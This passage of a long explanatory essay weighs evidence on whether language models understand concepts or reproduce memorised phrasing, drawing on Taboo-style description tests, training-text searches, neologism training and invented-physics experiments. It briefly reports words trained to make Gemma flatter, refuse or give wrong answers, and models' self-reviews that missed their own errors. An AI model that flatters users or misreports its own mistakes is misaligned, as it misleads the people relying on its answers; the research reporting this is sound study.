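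- In the version that blocked during writing, the model wrote freely until it finished a word. The software then compared the word's stem with the forbidden ones. If they matched, it went back to the start of the word, blocked the token that the model had chosen there, and let it continue from that point.

The last method left the output alone and changed the model's internal activity. Candussio and colleagues tried it only on Gemma, for which researchers had already trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity down into features. For each forbidden word, they gave Gemma the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and noted which feature was most active on it. They did this at layer 29 of the model's 34 layers. Then, while Gemma described the target, they changed its activity at that layer before every new token:

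h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × d

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the activity, ‖h‖ is its overall size, and d is the average of the directions for the card's forbidden words. The number α sets how strong the change is, and its sign moves the activity away from d. The prompt did not mention the forbidden words, so any avoidance had to come from this change.

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that kept all the rules. A description that gave away the target also counted as a failure.

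| Describer | No ban | Instruction | Blocked in advance | Blocked during writing | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 55.7 |
| gpt-oss without reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 | not tested |
| gpt-oss with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 | not tested |

Instructions worked well, especially when gpt-oss could reason first. Suppressing features worked much less well, perhaps partly because their directions were averaged. If a card has five forbidden words whose directions are roughly at right angles, each word's feature is suppressed only about a fifth as strongly as it would be alone. A model can also have several features for one word, and the researchers suppressed only the most active one.

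Token blocking makes most forbidden words impossible, but it did not bring gpt-oss close to 100%. Almost all of the failures were descriptions that contained the target, which the software did not block and nothing had told the model to avoid. Without reasoning, gpt-oss included the target on 17.5% of cards when the software blocked tokens, compared with 3.1% when it had an instruction.

### How often people guessed the word

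Eight people then read model-written descriptions of 80 of the cards and tried to name the target. They succeeded 30.77% of the time. The rate was 38.10% for descriptions written under token blocking, 31.03% under feature suppression and 23.44% under instruction.

People were far better describers. In another part of the study, the same eight people described words for each other. The others named the target from 95% of the spontaneous, spoken-style descriptions and 85% of the written ones, which the describer had time to think about. The written descriptions followed the rules 97.5% of the time, about as often as gpt-oss's did when it could reason and had an instruction (97.4%). If Candussio and colleagues had scored only whether descriptions followed the rules, they would have found almost no difference between this model and people who had time to think.

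Some of the model descriptions had nothing to do with the word. For *semolino* (semolina), Gemma described a hard, round bump on the skin when features were suppressed, and a small salty drop, such as a tear, when tokens were blocked. Gemma probably doesn't know the Italian word, so the circumlocution test worked here, since a fluent description that followed the rules showed that the concept was missing. Candussio and colleagues marked 25 of 160 descriptions as inappropriate. But failing to convey the word doesn't always mean that a model lacks the concept. For *falegname* (carpenter), gpt-oss described the art of working wood with saws, chisels and hammers. A reader would guess "carpentry" instead of "carpenter", though the model clearly knew what carpenters do.

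People guessed more words when the software blocked tokens than when the model had to follow an instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushes a model towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes it too cautious, so it leaves out useful information. If they are right, these models can say more about a concept than their first choice of words shows, and a strict ban brings it out, which would count in favour of the circumlocution test.

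But the evidence for this is weak. The percentages correspond to 24 correct guesses out of 63 with blocking and 15 out of 64 with an instruction. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. Leaked targets may also have raised the score for blocking. Averaged over the models, about 10% of the blocked descriptions contained the answer, compared with about 2% of the instructed ones. If the people in the study saw leaks at these rates and always guessed correctly when they did, removing the leaks would leave about 18 correct out of 57 with blocking and 14 out of 63 with an instruction, or 32% against 22%.

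The results for Gemma support the suggestion somewhat better, because it leaked the target on only 1.5% of cards both when it had an instruction and when the software blocked tokens in advance. Candussio and colleagues also used the two models as guessers, and checked whether the first token of the target was among the ten that the guesser rated most probable. With Gemma as both describer and guesser, this happened for 11.3% of instructed descriptions, 17.5% of blocked ones and 24.7% of those written with no ban. With gpt-oss as the guesser, the figures were 3.6%, 7.7% and 9.3%. Blocking therefore seems to have harmed Gemma's descriptions less than the instruction did, but these results don't show that it made them precise, and nobody measured precision or caution directly.

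The results for feature suppression need a similar correction. On the same measure, with Gemma guessing, these descriptions reached 21.1%, better than either instruction or blocking. Candussio and colleagues take this to mean that the model had lost the words but kept the associations behind them. A simpler explanation is that it still had the words. More than 40% of these descriptions contained a forbidden word or a close relative, and those words are banned because they give the answer away. Of the 29 descriptions that people read, another 13 or so were at least partly in English, French or Spanish. The software checked for Italian stems, so "snow" could pass on a card that banned *neve*.

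### How far the comparison with people goes

The gap between 95% and 31% overstates how much better people are. Candussio and colleagues note that the spontaneous descriptions came from a live exchange, in which the describer could adjust after wrong guesses, while the models had to write one fixed text. Nearly a fifth of the spontaneous descriptions also broke the strict version of the rules, mostly by using relatives of forbidden words. People's written descriptions are a fairer comparison, at 85% against the models' 31%. People and models described different cards, so differences between the words could explain some of this gap, but it is too wide for them to explain all of it.

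The cause of the gap is harder to identify, because people in the study did not guess from descriptions that the models wrote with no words banned. If they had named the right word for only 40% of those descriptions, the main problem would be that small models describe Italian words poorly. If they had named it for 85%, the main problem would be that the models relied on the phrases the card banned, as the sceptic expects. The study can't separate these explanations, but the semolina example suggests that ignorance of the vocabulary played some part.

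Candussio and colleagues also concluded that models are weak guessers, but their scoring method casts doubt on this. Instead of letting the models answer, they measured the probability each model gave to the target's first token right after reading the description. A model about to write "The word is carpenter" in Italian would give most of the probability to an article or a line break. This seems to have happened. Gemma almost never ranked the right token first, even for descriptions that people found easy, and its average probability for that token was below 0.3% in every condition on the full set of cards. Yet the right token quite often ranked between second and tenth. The problem is probably worse for gpt-oss, because OpenAI trained it to reason before answering, so its first token may belong to the reasoning. The measure can also credit wrong guesses. If a tokeniser splits *ombrello*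 (umbrella) after "omb", a model about to answer *ombra* (shadow) gets credit for *ombrello*.

Models that can write out a whole guess do much better. In 2023, the GPT-4 guesser in clembench found most of its words within three tries. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) describes an online game in which people describe a word such as "moon" without saying "night", "orbit", "lunar" or "full", and a model with only 0.6 billion weights guesses it. The developers chose the words partly by testing the guesser with another model as the describer, and kept those it found within eight rounds in at least four of five trials. The game therefore shows that a tiny model can recognise some everyday concepts from indirect descriptions, but it doesn't show how many such concepts the model can recognise.

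There is very little direct evidence about the frontier models of 2026. Candussio and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro describe ten cards that the two small models and all eight people also described. With Gemma guessing, the target's first token was in the top ten for 25% of Claude's descriptions, 30% of Gemini's and 30% of people's. These similar scores are weak evidence that the large models were as good as people, because ten cards are too few to detect anything except a huge difference, and the guesser was the same small model, scored in the same doubtful way. No person in the study tried to guess words from the large models' descriptions. It would be surprising if the large models did as badly as the small ones, given how well GPT-4 played in English three years earlier.

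A high score from two models playing together would still need careful interpretation. Both have learned from much the same text, so the guesser may recognise a stock phrase that the describer has reproduced, as in the winter game, without either model using the concept for anything else. Human guessers reduce this problem only slightly, because people know the stock phrases too. A model trained today may also have been trained on successful clues for the test words, since Schlangen and colleagues publish more than three gigabytes of transcripts of clembench games, and Li and Horst and colleagues have used winning Taboo games as training material.

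## Searching the training text for the model's phrasing

If a model memorised its description of an umbrella, the original should be somewhere in its training text. A few developers publish their models' training text in full, so researchers can search it for the description.

They usually cut the description into overlapping runs of n words, known as n-grams, and look up each run in the training text. This gives them the longest run that also appears in the training text, and the share of runs that don't appear there at all. That share is the n-gram novelty:

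n-gram novelty = (runs of n words that are not in the training text) ÷ (all runs of n words in the description)

### One description at several values of n

Suppose that a model's entire training text consists of three invented sentences:

- A folding canopy on a stick that protects you from rain.
- The tent has a waterproof cover on a pole.
- A hat shields you from the sun.

The model then describes an umbrella as "a folding cover on a pole that shields you from rain". The description has 11 words, so it contains 10 runs of 2 words, 9 runs of 3 words, and so on.

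| Words in a run (n) | Runs in the description | Runs not in the training text | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 100% |

With n = 2, the model appears to have mostly reused old wording, while with n = 5, everything it wrote appears new. The longest match, "cover on a pole", comes from the sentence about the tent. But the description is the canopy sentence with three words replaced, and it shares no run longer than three words with that sentence. The search therefore misses a near-copy and points to the wrong source.

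Training text can run to trillions of words, too many to read through for each search, so researchers build an index beforehand. Their software takes the passage that starts at each word of the text and sorts these passages alphabetically, which puts every passage beginning "cover on a pole" in one place. A program finds that place by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens this way takes about 42 halvings.

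OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that uses an index of this kind to search the open training data of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. For one of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents. It finds the longest runs of words in an answer that appear word for word in the data and shows the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

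OLMoTrace doesn't measure how much of an answer the model copied, though. To keep the screen readable, it selects about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, preferring long matches with rare words. It selects that many even when the matches are short, so nearly any answer will have highlights. The documents containing the matches may also have little to do with the answer. When GPT-4o graded the top-ranked documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, the average was 1.82.

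### How much of what models write is new

The 2021 study *How much do language models copy from their training data?* found that runs of more than six words were new more often in early models' text than in human-written text. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found the reverse for Pythia, a family of larger models with a public training text of 334 billion tokens. They compared 500 texts by the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion weights, with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the cutoff date of Pythia's training text.

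About 8% of the model's two-token runs were new, compared with 5% in the human text. But the model was less original than people for runs of more than four tokens. At ten tokens, 93% of the model's runs were new, compared with 98% of people's. Merrill and colleagues also measured the longest run ending at each token that could be found in the training text. These runs averaged 6.2 tokens for the model and 4.7 for people. Many of the copied runs were software licences and standard computer code, which have little to do with describing things.

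These figures depend on how the software picks each token. When the researchers made it favour likelier tokens more strongly, only 71% of the model's ten-token sequences were new. So a setting unrelated to the model's concepts can change the result a lot.

*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent comparison that used tasks closer to the circumlocution test. The researchers asked a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights to solve practical problems with everyday objects and to write single lines of poetry. They checked runs of four to six words against the training text, because it contains almost all shorter runs and almost no longer ones. The table gives the share of runs that aren't in the training text, both for the model's output and for the reference answers supplied with each set of tasks, which stood in for average human writing.

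| Text | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical problems, reference answers | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| Practical problems, OLMo | 30% | 56% | 78% |
| Lines of poetry, reference answers | 19% | 36% | 46% |
| Lines of poetry, OLMo | 40% | 71% | 87% |

In most of these comparisons, the amount of overlap with the training text also depends more on n, the number of words in each run, than on who wrote the text. OLMo reused slightly more wording from the training text than the reference answers did on practical problems, and much less in poetry. These results count against the idea that models mainly paste together long passages. We can learn little from them about common phrasing, because nearly all runs of two or three words appear in the training text, whoever writes them.

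### Near-copies that a search misses

Real searches also fail when words are swapped, as the search in the umbrella example did. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the researchers had renamed items such as variables. Each new name interrupted the match and left only short runs of matching text that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first.

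Models can also memorise text from many slightly different versions. For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers added test sequences to a model's training text and measured how well they could tell from the model which sequences it had seen. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies of a sequence gave a score of 0.90. Ten versions with about a third of their tokens replaced gave 0.68, compared with 0.59 for one exact copy. The web surely contains hundreds of slightly different definitions of an umbrella, so a model could have memorised what they have in common even if its own wording appears nowhere in the training text.

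Some newer searches can find paraphrases. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. It accepts a passage if its words are close enough to those in the query, even if it has an extra or missing word. In a test of finding paraphrases, it scored 84.3, compared with 65.5 for an exact search.

The researchers also searched 1.4 trillion tokens of web text for 2,564 questions from tests for language models. An exact search flagged 338 questions. The tolerant search flagged 36 more, and the researchers checked these by hand and found that 29 were real near-copies. So exact search missed some, but not many, of the near-copies that the tolerant search can detect. The tolerant search compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would probably miss a description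 that replaced "protects you from rain" with "keeps you dry".

A search that allows inexact matches can also return phrases with a different meaning. When Yoneda and colleagues searched for "olympics gold medalist", the software rated "olympics silver medalist" as more similar (84.8%) than "olympic gold medallist" (82.0%). In Taboo, a describer who said "silver" instead of "gold" would lead the guesser to the wrong medal.

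Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared whole passages by meaning. They searched the training text of SmolLM, a family of small open models, for the passages closest to the models' output, then divided the similarity by the typical similarity for new human writing. A score of 1 means the output is about as close to the training text as a person's writing would be. The original SmolLM models scored about 1 when they continued human-written text.

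Scores for single answers are harder to interpret. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one version of SmolLM2 answered that it isn't harmful, which scored 4.88. A version with extra training to follow instructions answered that gum can cause a blockage and is best avoided, which scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues counted both answers as correct, but the more original one is worse, because the test's own answer is that gum passes through the digestive system.

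A more basic problem with searching by meaning is that the training text contains correct descriptions of umbrellas, so any correct description will resemble one of them, whether or not the model memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* notes that it is hard to design a measure of similar meaning that detects memorisation without confusing it with generalisation. The tolerant word-by-word search is a compromise between an exact search, which misses copies with swapped words, and a search by meaning, which flags almost every correct description.

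Wording can also be new because it is bad. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers annotated expressions in text by people and by AI systems, counting an expression as creative only if it was original and made sense. They judged about 91% of the quarter with the highest n-gram novelty not to be creative. In text from open models, expressions with higher n-gram novelty also tended to fit their context less well. A search for memorised descriptions should therefore include only descriptions from which a guesser found the right word.

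### Matches that prove little

A match shows only that the model could have taken the phrase from its training text. Someone who understands umbrellas may also say that one "keeps you dry when it rains", a phrase that is common on the web. In Merrill and colleagues' comparison, people's writing matched Pythia's training text for 4.7 tokens on average, though they presumably hadn't read most of the documents in it.

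OLMoTrace's examples include the statement that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". This wording appears verbatim in the training data, but anyone who knows the fact would phrase it in much the same way. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn OLMoTrace users not to treat the documents it retrieves as the cause of an answer. To show that the documents caused the answer, researchers would have to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed.

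It also matters which part of an answer matches the training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions and found little copying. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The 1% figure is limited evidence of independent judgement, because a decision is usually just a few words long. Similarly, if a Taboo description of an umbrella matches on "it is a thing that you" but not on "turns inside out in a strong wind", the part that identifies the umbrella is new.

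### Why common concepts get better descriptions

Researchers can also look for memorisation without matching wording. If a model mostly reproduces its training text, it should do best on what appears most often in that text.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model was more likely to answer correctly about facts that were more common in its training text. The researchers asked a 7-billion-weight OLMo model about 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. They estimated how common each fact was by counting the training documents that mention both halves of it, such as "France" and "Paris". The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

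That figure describes success rates over many facts. The number of documents a fact appears in is much less useful for predicting whether the model will get that particular fact right. In English, the best simple rule predicted a correct answer whenever a fact appeared in at least 108 documents. The rule was right for 82% of the facts, but the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done almost as well.

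The strength of the pattern also depends on the task. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that models' performance closely followed the wording of the training text for trivia questions, less closely for exam questions on many subjects, and not significantly for translation. Plainly defining an umbrella is probably more like answering trivia. Writing a clue that must avoid five forbidden words may be less like it, but none of these studies tested that task.

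Even a strong effect of frequency would not show that a model lacks the concept. It would fit understanding as well as memorisation, as GPT-3.5's higher Taboo scores for common words do, since a model could learn what umbrellas are from mentions of them at funerals, on beaches and in lost property offices. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) links frequency to how models represent facts internally. The more often the training text mentions the terms of a relation such as country and capital, the better a single simple operation inside the model captures the step from one to the other. So frequency seems to improve a model's representations as well as its stock of phrases.

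Studies of definitions don't find that models steadily improve with word frequency. In *Towards Automated Lexicography*, Ide, Nohejl and colleagues (2026) had models define 250 Japanese words and found that more frequent words got slightly worse scores, with correlations of −0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.28 for GPT-5.5. The scoring rewarded definitions that covered every sense of a word, and the most frequent words averaged about 2.5 senses, compared with 1.3 for the least frequent. But GPT-5.5's overall scores had almost no correlation with whether a word had several senses, so this doesn't fully explain the result. Even the least frequent words occurred about three times per million, so the models had probably seen all of them many times.

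Two earlier studies found that models did best with moderately common words. In *Word Definitions from Large Language Models* (2023), these words got the best definitions, though the differences were small. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024), models had to name a word from its description and had the most trouble with very common and very rare words.

A better test would separate how often the training text mentions a thing from how often it describes it. An aglet is the tip of a shoelace, and people who use the word are often explaining what it means. A researcher could compare it with an equally rare word that writers use without explanation. If the model describes aglets much better, it probably relies on ready-made descriptions. If it describes both equally well, it has probably learned the second word's meaning from ordinary mentions. The counts Liu, Wang and colleagues used can't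 separate mentions from descriptions, because they include any document that contains both names, whatever it says about them.

### Models with secret training text

Most leading developers don't disclose what they train their models on. In Ananya's article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Erik Arakelyan of the University of Copenhagen says that outsiders can't prove whether a model has seen a given test unless its developer releases the training data.

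Even when a model's weights are public, its complete training data usually isn't. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) needed this data and used three models for which it was public. The largest was OLMo 3, with 32 billion weights. The index of its training data took up 52 terabytes and required at least 60,000 hours of processor time to build.

Nearly all the evidence on copying therefore comes from models much weaker than the leading ones of 2026. It is hard to say whether the leading models copy more or less. Merrill and colleagues found that larger Pythia models reused more of their training text, and Davydov and colleagues found the same for SmolLM2. But in Padmakumar and colleagues' study, extra training to follow instructions made OLMo's wording more original. Today's chatbots are larger and have also had more of this training.

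Researchers can search the public web instead. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) did this for chatbots' answers to ordinary requests and found that the answers routinely contained snippets of web text. In extreme cases, nearly the whole answer matched existing text, often from several sources. But a matching page may not have been in the training data, and failing to find a match is even weaker evidence of what the training data contained, because developers may also train on books and other material that isn't online.

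When the training text is secret, a method from Merullo and colleagues can partly substitute for searching it. They trained a program that uses measurements of a model's internal activity to estimate how often a term appeared in its training text, and the program worked fairly well on another model with different training data. The method could show whether a concept was common in the training text, but not how the text described it, and it requires access to the model's internals.

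### Evidence for and against memorisation

In a good test, researchers would give the same Taboo cards to people and to a model whose training text is public. They would keep the descriptions that led a guesser to the word, then search the training text for both exact and approximate matches to them.

If the memorisation explanation is right, the model's descriptions should have much longer matches in the training text than people's descriptions do, and the matching documents should describe the same thing. The model should also do much worse on cards for which no such document exists. The strongest evidence for memorisation would come from retraining the model without the ready-made descriptions of umbrellas, but with all the other mentions of them, and finding that it could no longer describe an umbrella.

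Memorisation would be a less likely explanation if the model's matches with the training text were no longer than people's, and if descriptions without a near-copy in that text worked as well as the rest. The evidence against memorisation would be stronger if the retrained model could still describe umbrellas from ordinary mentions of them.

A search that finds no match can make it unlikely that the model copied a particular passage, whether word for word or with a few synonyms swapped. It can't rule out that the model relied on common phrasing, which doesn't depend on any one passage. In the likelihood ratio, the chance of passing without understanding would therefore fall, but not to zero. Testers who can't search the training text can instead invent a concept that nobody has described.

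## Describing concepts that the training text does not contain

Suppose a tester invents the plonnet, an upside-down umbrella that people carry to collect rainwater. No training text describes plonnets, so a model can't have memorised a description of one. But the tester still has to tell the model about them, and if the prompt defines the word, the model can reword the definition. A better test gives only indirect information, for example that Maria emptied her plonnet into the bath and that nobody takes one out in dry weather, and then asks what a plonnet is.

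A model that answers "an upside-down umbrella for catching rain" has still used familiar phrases, as a person would. But because the training text doesn't contain the concept, the model can't copy a ready-made combination of phrases and has to work out from the hints which ones apply. Researchers have tried this control with new words and invented laws of physics, and a forum post has proposed trying it with invented languages.

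### A new word for a way of answering

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught new words to the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. A language model stores each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers added a token to Gemma's vocabulary and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, "accurate" or "single". They then trained only the new token's embedding.

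The training examples came from 700 questions, each followed by a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token. Each example paired an answer that showed the intended behaviour with an ordinary answer, and training made the first more probable. None of the examples explained what the token meant.

To measure how well a word worked, the researchers calculated how far it moved Gemma from its ordinary behaviour towards the training answers:

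gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) ÷ (score of the training answers − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for one new word averaged 1.2. When the request included that word, its answers averaged 1.9 sentences, closing 98% of the gap.

The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant. Gemma could read the word but not write it, so it had to describe its meaning in other words. In one version, they asked for synonyms. In another, they asked 12 questions, such as what "~short" responses are like, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one instruction.

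Finally, in what they call plug-in evaluation, they replaced the new word with the synonym or instruction and checked whether the behaviour returned. If Gemma's synonym for "~short" is "concise", then asking for a concise answer should shorten its answers about as much as asking for a ~short one. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed.

| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | Most common synonym | Best synonym |
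|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Overusing "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusing to answer | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

The long descriptions worked almost as well as the words themselves, but this may not be entirely because Gemma described the concepts well. Its 12 replies also displayed the behaviour they were meant to describe, and Gemini saw all of them. When the researchers asked what flattering responses are like, Gemma called them "almost robotic, and often overly formal" in one reply and a playful way of avoiding a direct answer in two others. These descriptions are wrong, but most of the 12 replies were full of compliments. Gemini probably recognised the flattery from these compliments,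 since its instruction told Gemma to begin with a warm compliment. That instruction closed 100% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like". Gemma's description of the one-sentence word was more accurate. It described the answers as "complete, self-contained sentences expressed in exactly one sentence".

A bad description can also pass the plug-in check. The training answers for the "wrong answers" word were factually wrong, but Gemini instructed Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters. That closed 127% of the gap, presumably because the model that scored the answers rated gibberish as very wrong. Good descriptions can fail too. Gemma's synonyms for the "long answers" word included "detailed", "lengthy" and "voluminous", which any human guesser would accept. Yet asking for a detailed answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter,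 and "voluminous", the most effective synonym, closed only 24% of the gap.

### Synonyms that look odd to people

In an early experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the one-sentence word. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "void" and "lack". The researchers tried "Give me a lack answer" anyway. Gemma's average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median fell from 37 to 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe and a "lack answer", Gemma wrote little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call words like this machine-only synonyms.

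Hewitt's blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* suggests that "lack" describes the learned word better than "single-sentence" does, because asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. But "lack" closed only 65% of the gap in sentence count. It also may not be a machine-only synonym. The researchers didn't test people, who might also leave things out when asked for a "lack answer."

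Some of the odd synonyms probably came from the starting embeddings. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "identical", "corresponding" and "accurate" itself. The word for overusing "like" started with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single". "Accurate" also closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so a synonym can partly pass the plug-in check because of how Gemma responds to the starting word.

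The starting word can't explain everything. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained similar words in another model, Mistral 7B, starting from "general". For a word trained to produce short answers, the model gave the synonyms "brief", "succinct", "momentary" and "fleeting", none of which resembles "general". But "momentary" and "fleeting" describe short periods of time rather than short texts. The model seems to have connected the new word with "short" in all its senses.

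The main limit of this design is that only the word was new, since the training text contains a lot of discussion of short answers and flattery. A correct reply shows that the model connected a behaviour it had learned from examples with ordinary language for that behaviour, which it could not have done by repeating a memorised passage. Once it had made that connection, it could use stock phrases to describe the behaviour.

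A stricter test would use a behaviour that has no name. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word on answers that were more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. The word worked on 67% of test questions, compared with 28% when the prompt contained only examples. They ran the plug-in check only on the seven simple behaviours in the table, so not on this word. *Concept Tokens* (2026) used an invented object, the "Austral Tower", alongside the Eiffel Tower. No outside text describes the Austral Tower, but the researchers trained its token on a description they supplied, so the model could describe the tower by rewording that description.

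It is also unclear how much these tokens behave like words. When Hewitt and colleagues varied the wording of the request, the average share of the gap closed for five of the behaviours fell from 101% to 75%. Training on more varied requests raised it to 96%, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) later used several forms of question to teach new words. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) taught a small model the made-up word "wug" from pictures. The model then chose correctly between "wug" and "wugs" in most of the sentences the researchers tried.

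### Working out the laws of an invented world

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave models observations from worlds with different physics. In one, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration (F = ma). Zhang did not state this law and gave the models only 12 everyday observations. For example, a block under a steady pull moves at a constant speed, moves twice as fast under twice the pull, and stops the instant the pull ends. Zhang also banned words such as "velocity", "mass" and "energy", so the models had to describe the law under rules much like those of Taboo.

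Each trial had four stages:

1. The model inferred rules from the observations.
2. It rewrote the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply them.
3. It used the rewritten rules to predict what would happen in new situations.
4. It reviewed its own work for mistakes.

Every stage ran in a new session that contained only the model's earlier written answers, so the predictions had to come from the rules it had written down. Two AI judges, Claude and GPT, marked the answers, and a person settled their disagreements. A model passed a trial only if it passed the first two stages and got every prediction right. In two of the three worlds, the rules also had to be well organised, without repetition and with references showing which rules followed from others. The review did not count towards a pass. Each model had five trials in each world.

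| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

The total for F = mv understates what the models could do. GPT-5.5 inferred, rewrote and applied the rules correctly in all five trials, and failed three only because its rules were badly organised. Without the requirement that rules be well organised, the total would be 9 of 15. Zhang reports in *PhysLit*, the study's public repository, that adding one paragraph to the prompt raised the total from 1 of 15 to 6. The paragraph asked for the smallest set of rules, with cross-references. The models could hardly have learned any physics from it, so the pass rate depends partly on how clearly the prompt described the kind of answer Zhang wanted.

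Gemini's results show that a model can fail to describe a law but still use it. Gemini failed the first stage in four trials, which Zhang attributes to its falling back on F = ma. In three of those trials, its rules were still good enough for it to make correct predictions throughout.

### What the comparison with Aristotle can show

In Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall faster than light ones, and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. Many texts describe this world, unlike the other two. The models did slightly worse here than with F = mv, although we might expect them to do better if they depended on ready-made descriptions. All 15 Aristotelian trials met the requirement for well-organised rules, so the fairer comparison is 6 passes against 9.

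A difference of three trials could easily be chance, and the two worlds differ in other ways. The Aristotelian rules had to cover eight points instead of six. Most text about Aristotle's physics also explains why it is wrong, so familiarity could have hurt the models as well as helped them. Claude, for example, once described objects as "denser", although density was a banned concept. F = mv is also somewhat familiar, because many beginners believe, much as Aristotle did, that motion needs a continuing push, and physics teachers have written a lot about this mistake.

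On some of the Aristotelian questions, a model that recognised Aristotle and recalled memorised text about his views would even have an advantage over one that reasoned only from the evidence. One question asks what a feather would do in a chamber with no air. The expected answer is that such a chamber can't exist, because Aristotle rejected the idea of a vacuum, but none of the 12 observations implies this. Claude failed one trial by predicting that the feather would fall straight down, which is a sensible conclusion from the observation that a pebble falls faster through air than through honey.

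### Right direction, wrong amount

In Decay World, every quantity that one can measure directly loses 1% of its value each second. The observations include three sets of figures from which a model can find this rate. The swing of a weight on a spring, for example, shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, so the fraction left after each second is

(3.7 ÷ 10)^(1/100) ≈ 0.99

The figures for a cooling cup of water and a spinning top give the same rate of decay, 1% per second. The models had to infer this shared rate and apply it to other cases. For example, a flywheel turning at 200 radians per second should slow to 200 × 0.99^100, or about 73, after 100 seconds. Four of the eight trials that failed the first stage did so because the model's answer did not give a single rate for everything.

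The models made 60 numerical predictions in this world. They got 37 right, and in the other 23 they predicted the right direction of change but the wrong amount. The correct amounts are better evidence of understanding than the correct directions. Nearly all the observations describe something shrinking or slowing down, so a model could get the direction right by predicting more of the same, without knowing the rule. But no existing text says that perfectly insulated tea at 400 kelvin cools to 219 kelvin in a minute, and under ordinary physics the tea would stay hot.

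Zhang found that the wrong amounts usually came from assuming that energy decays. A pendulum's swing is roughly proportional to the square root of its energy. If the energy lost 1% each second, a swing of 10° would shrink to about 8.6° after 30 seconds, while the rule of Decay World gives 7.4°. Applying the decay to energy is a mistake because it conflicts with the figures for the spring. A question about a marble in orbit is less clear-cut. The observations include a shrinking orbit but no figures for it, so a model has to assume that the radius itself loses 1% each second. According to *PhysLit*, some answers instead used ordinary orbital mechanics to derive the radius from the marble's speed.

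The total of 0 out of 15 is also partly a result of the scoring. Each trial had four numerical predictions. If a model got each one right 62% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right in only about 14% of trials, or two trials in 15. Gemini got all four right in one trial, but had failed both earlier stages. The models could therefore have a real but unreliable grasp of the rule and still score zero. Their own reviews don't help show whether they understood the rule, since in 10 of the 15 failed trials the model reported no earlier error.

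### Two languages and no dictionary

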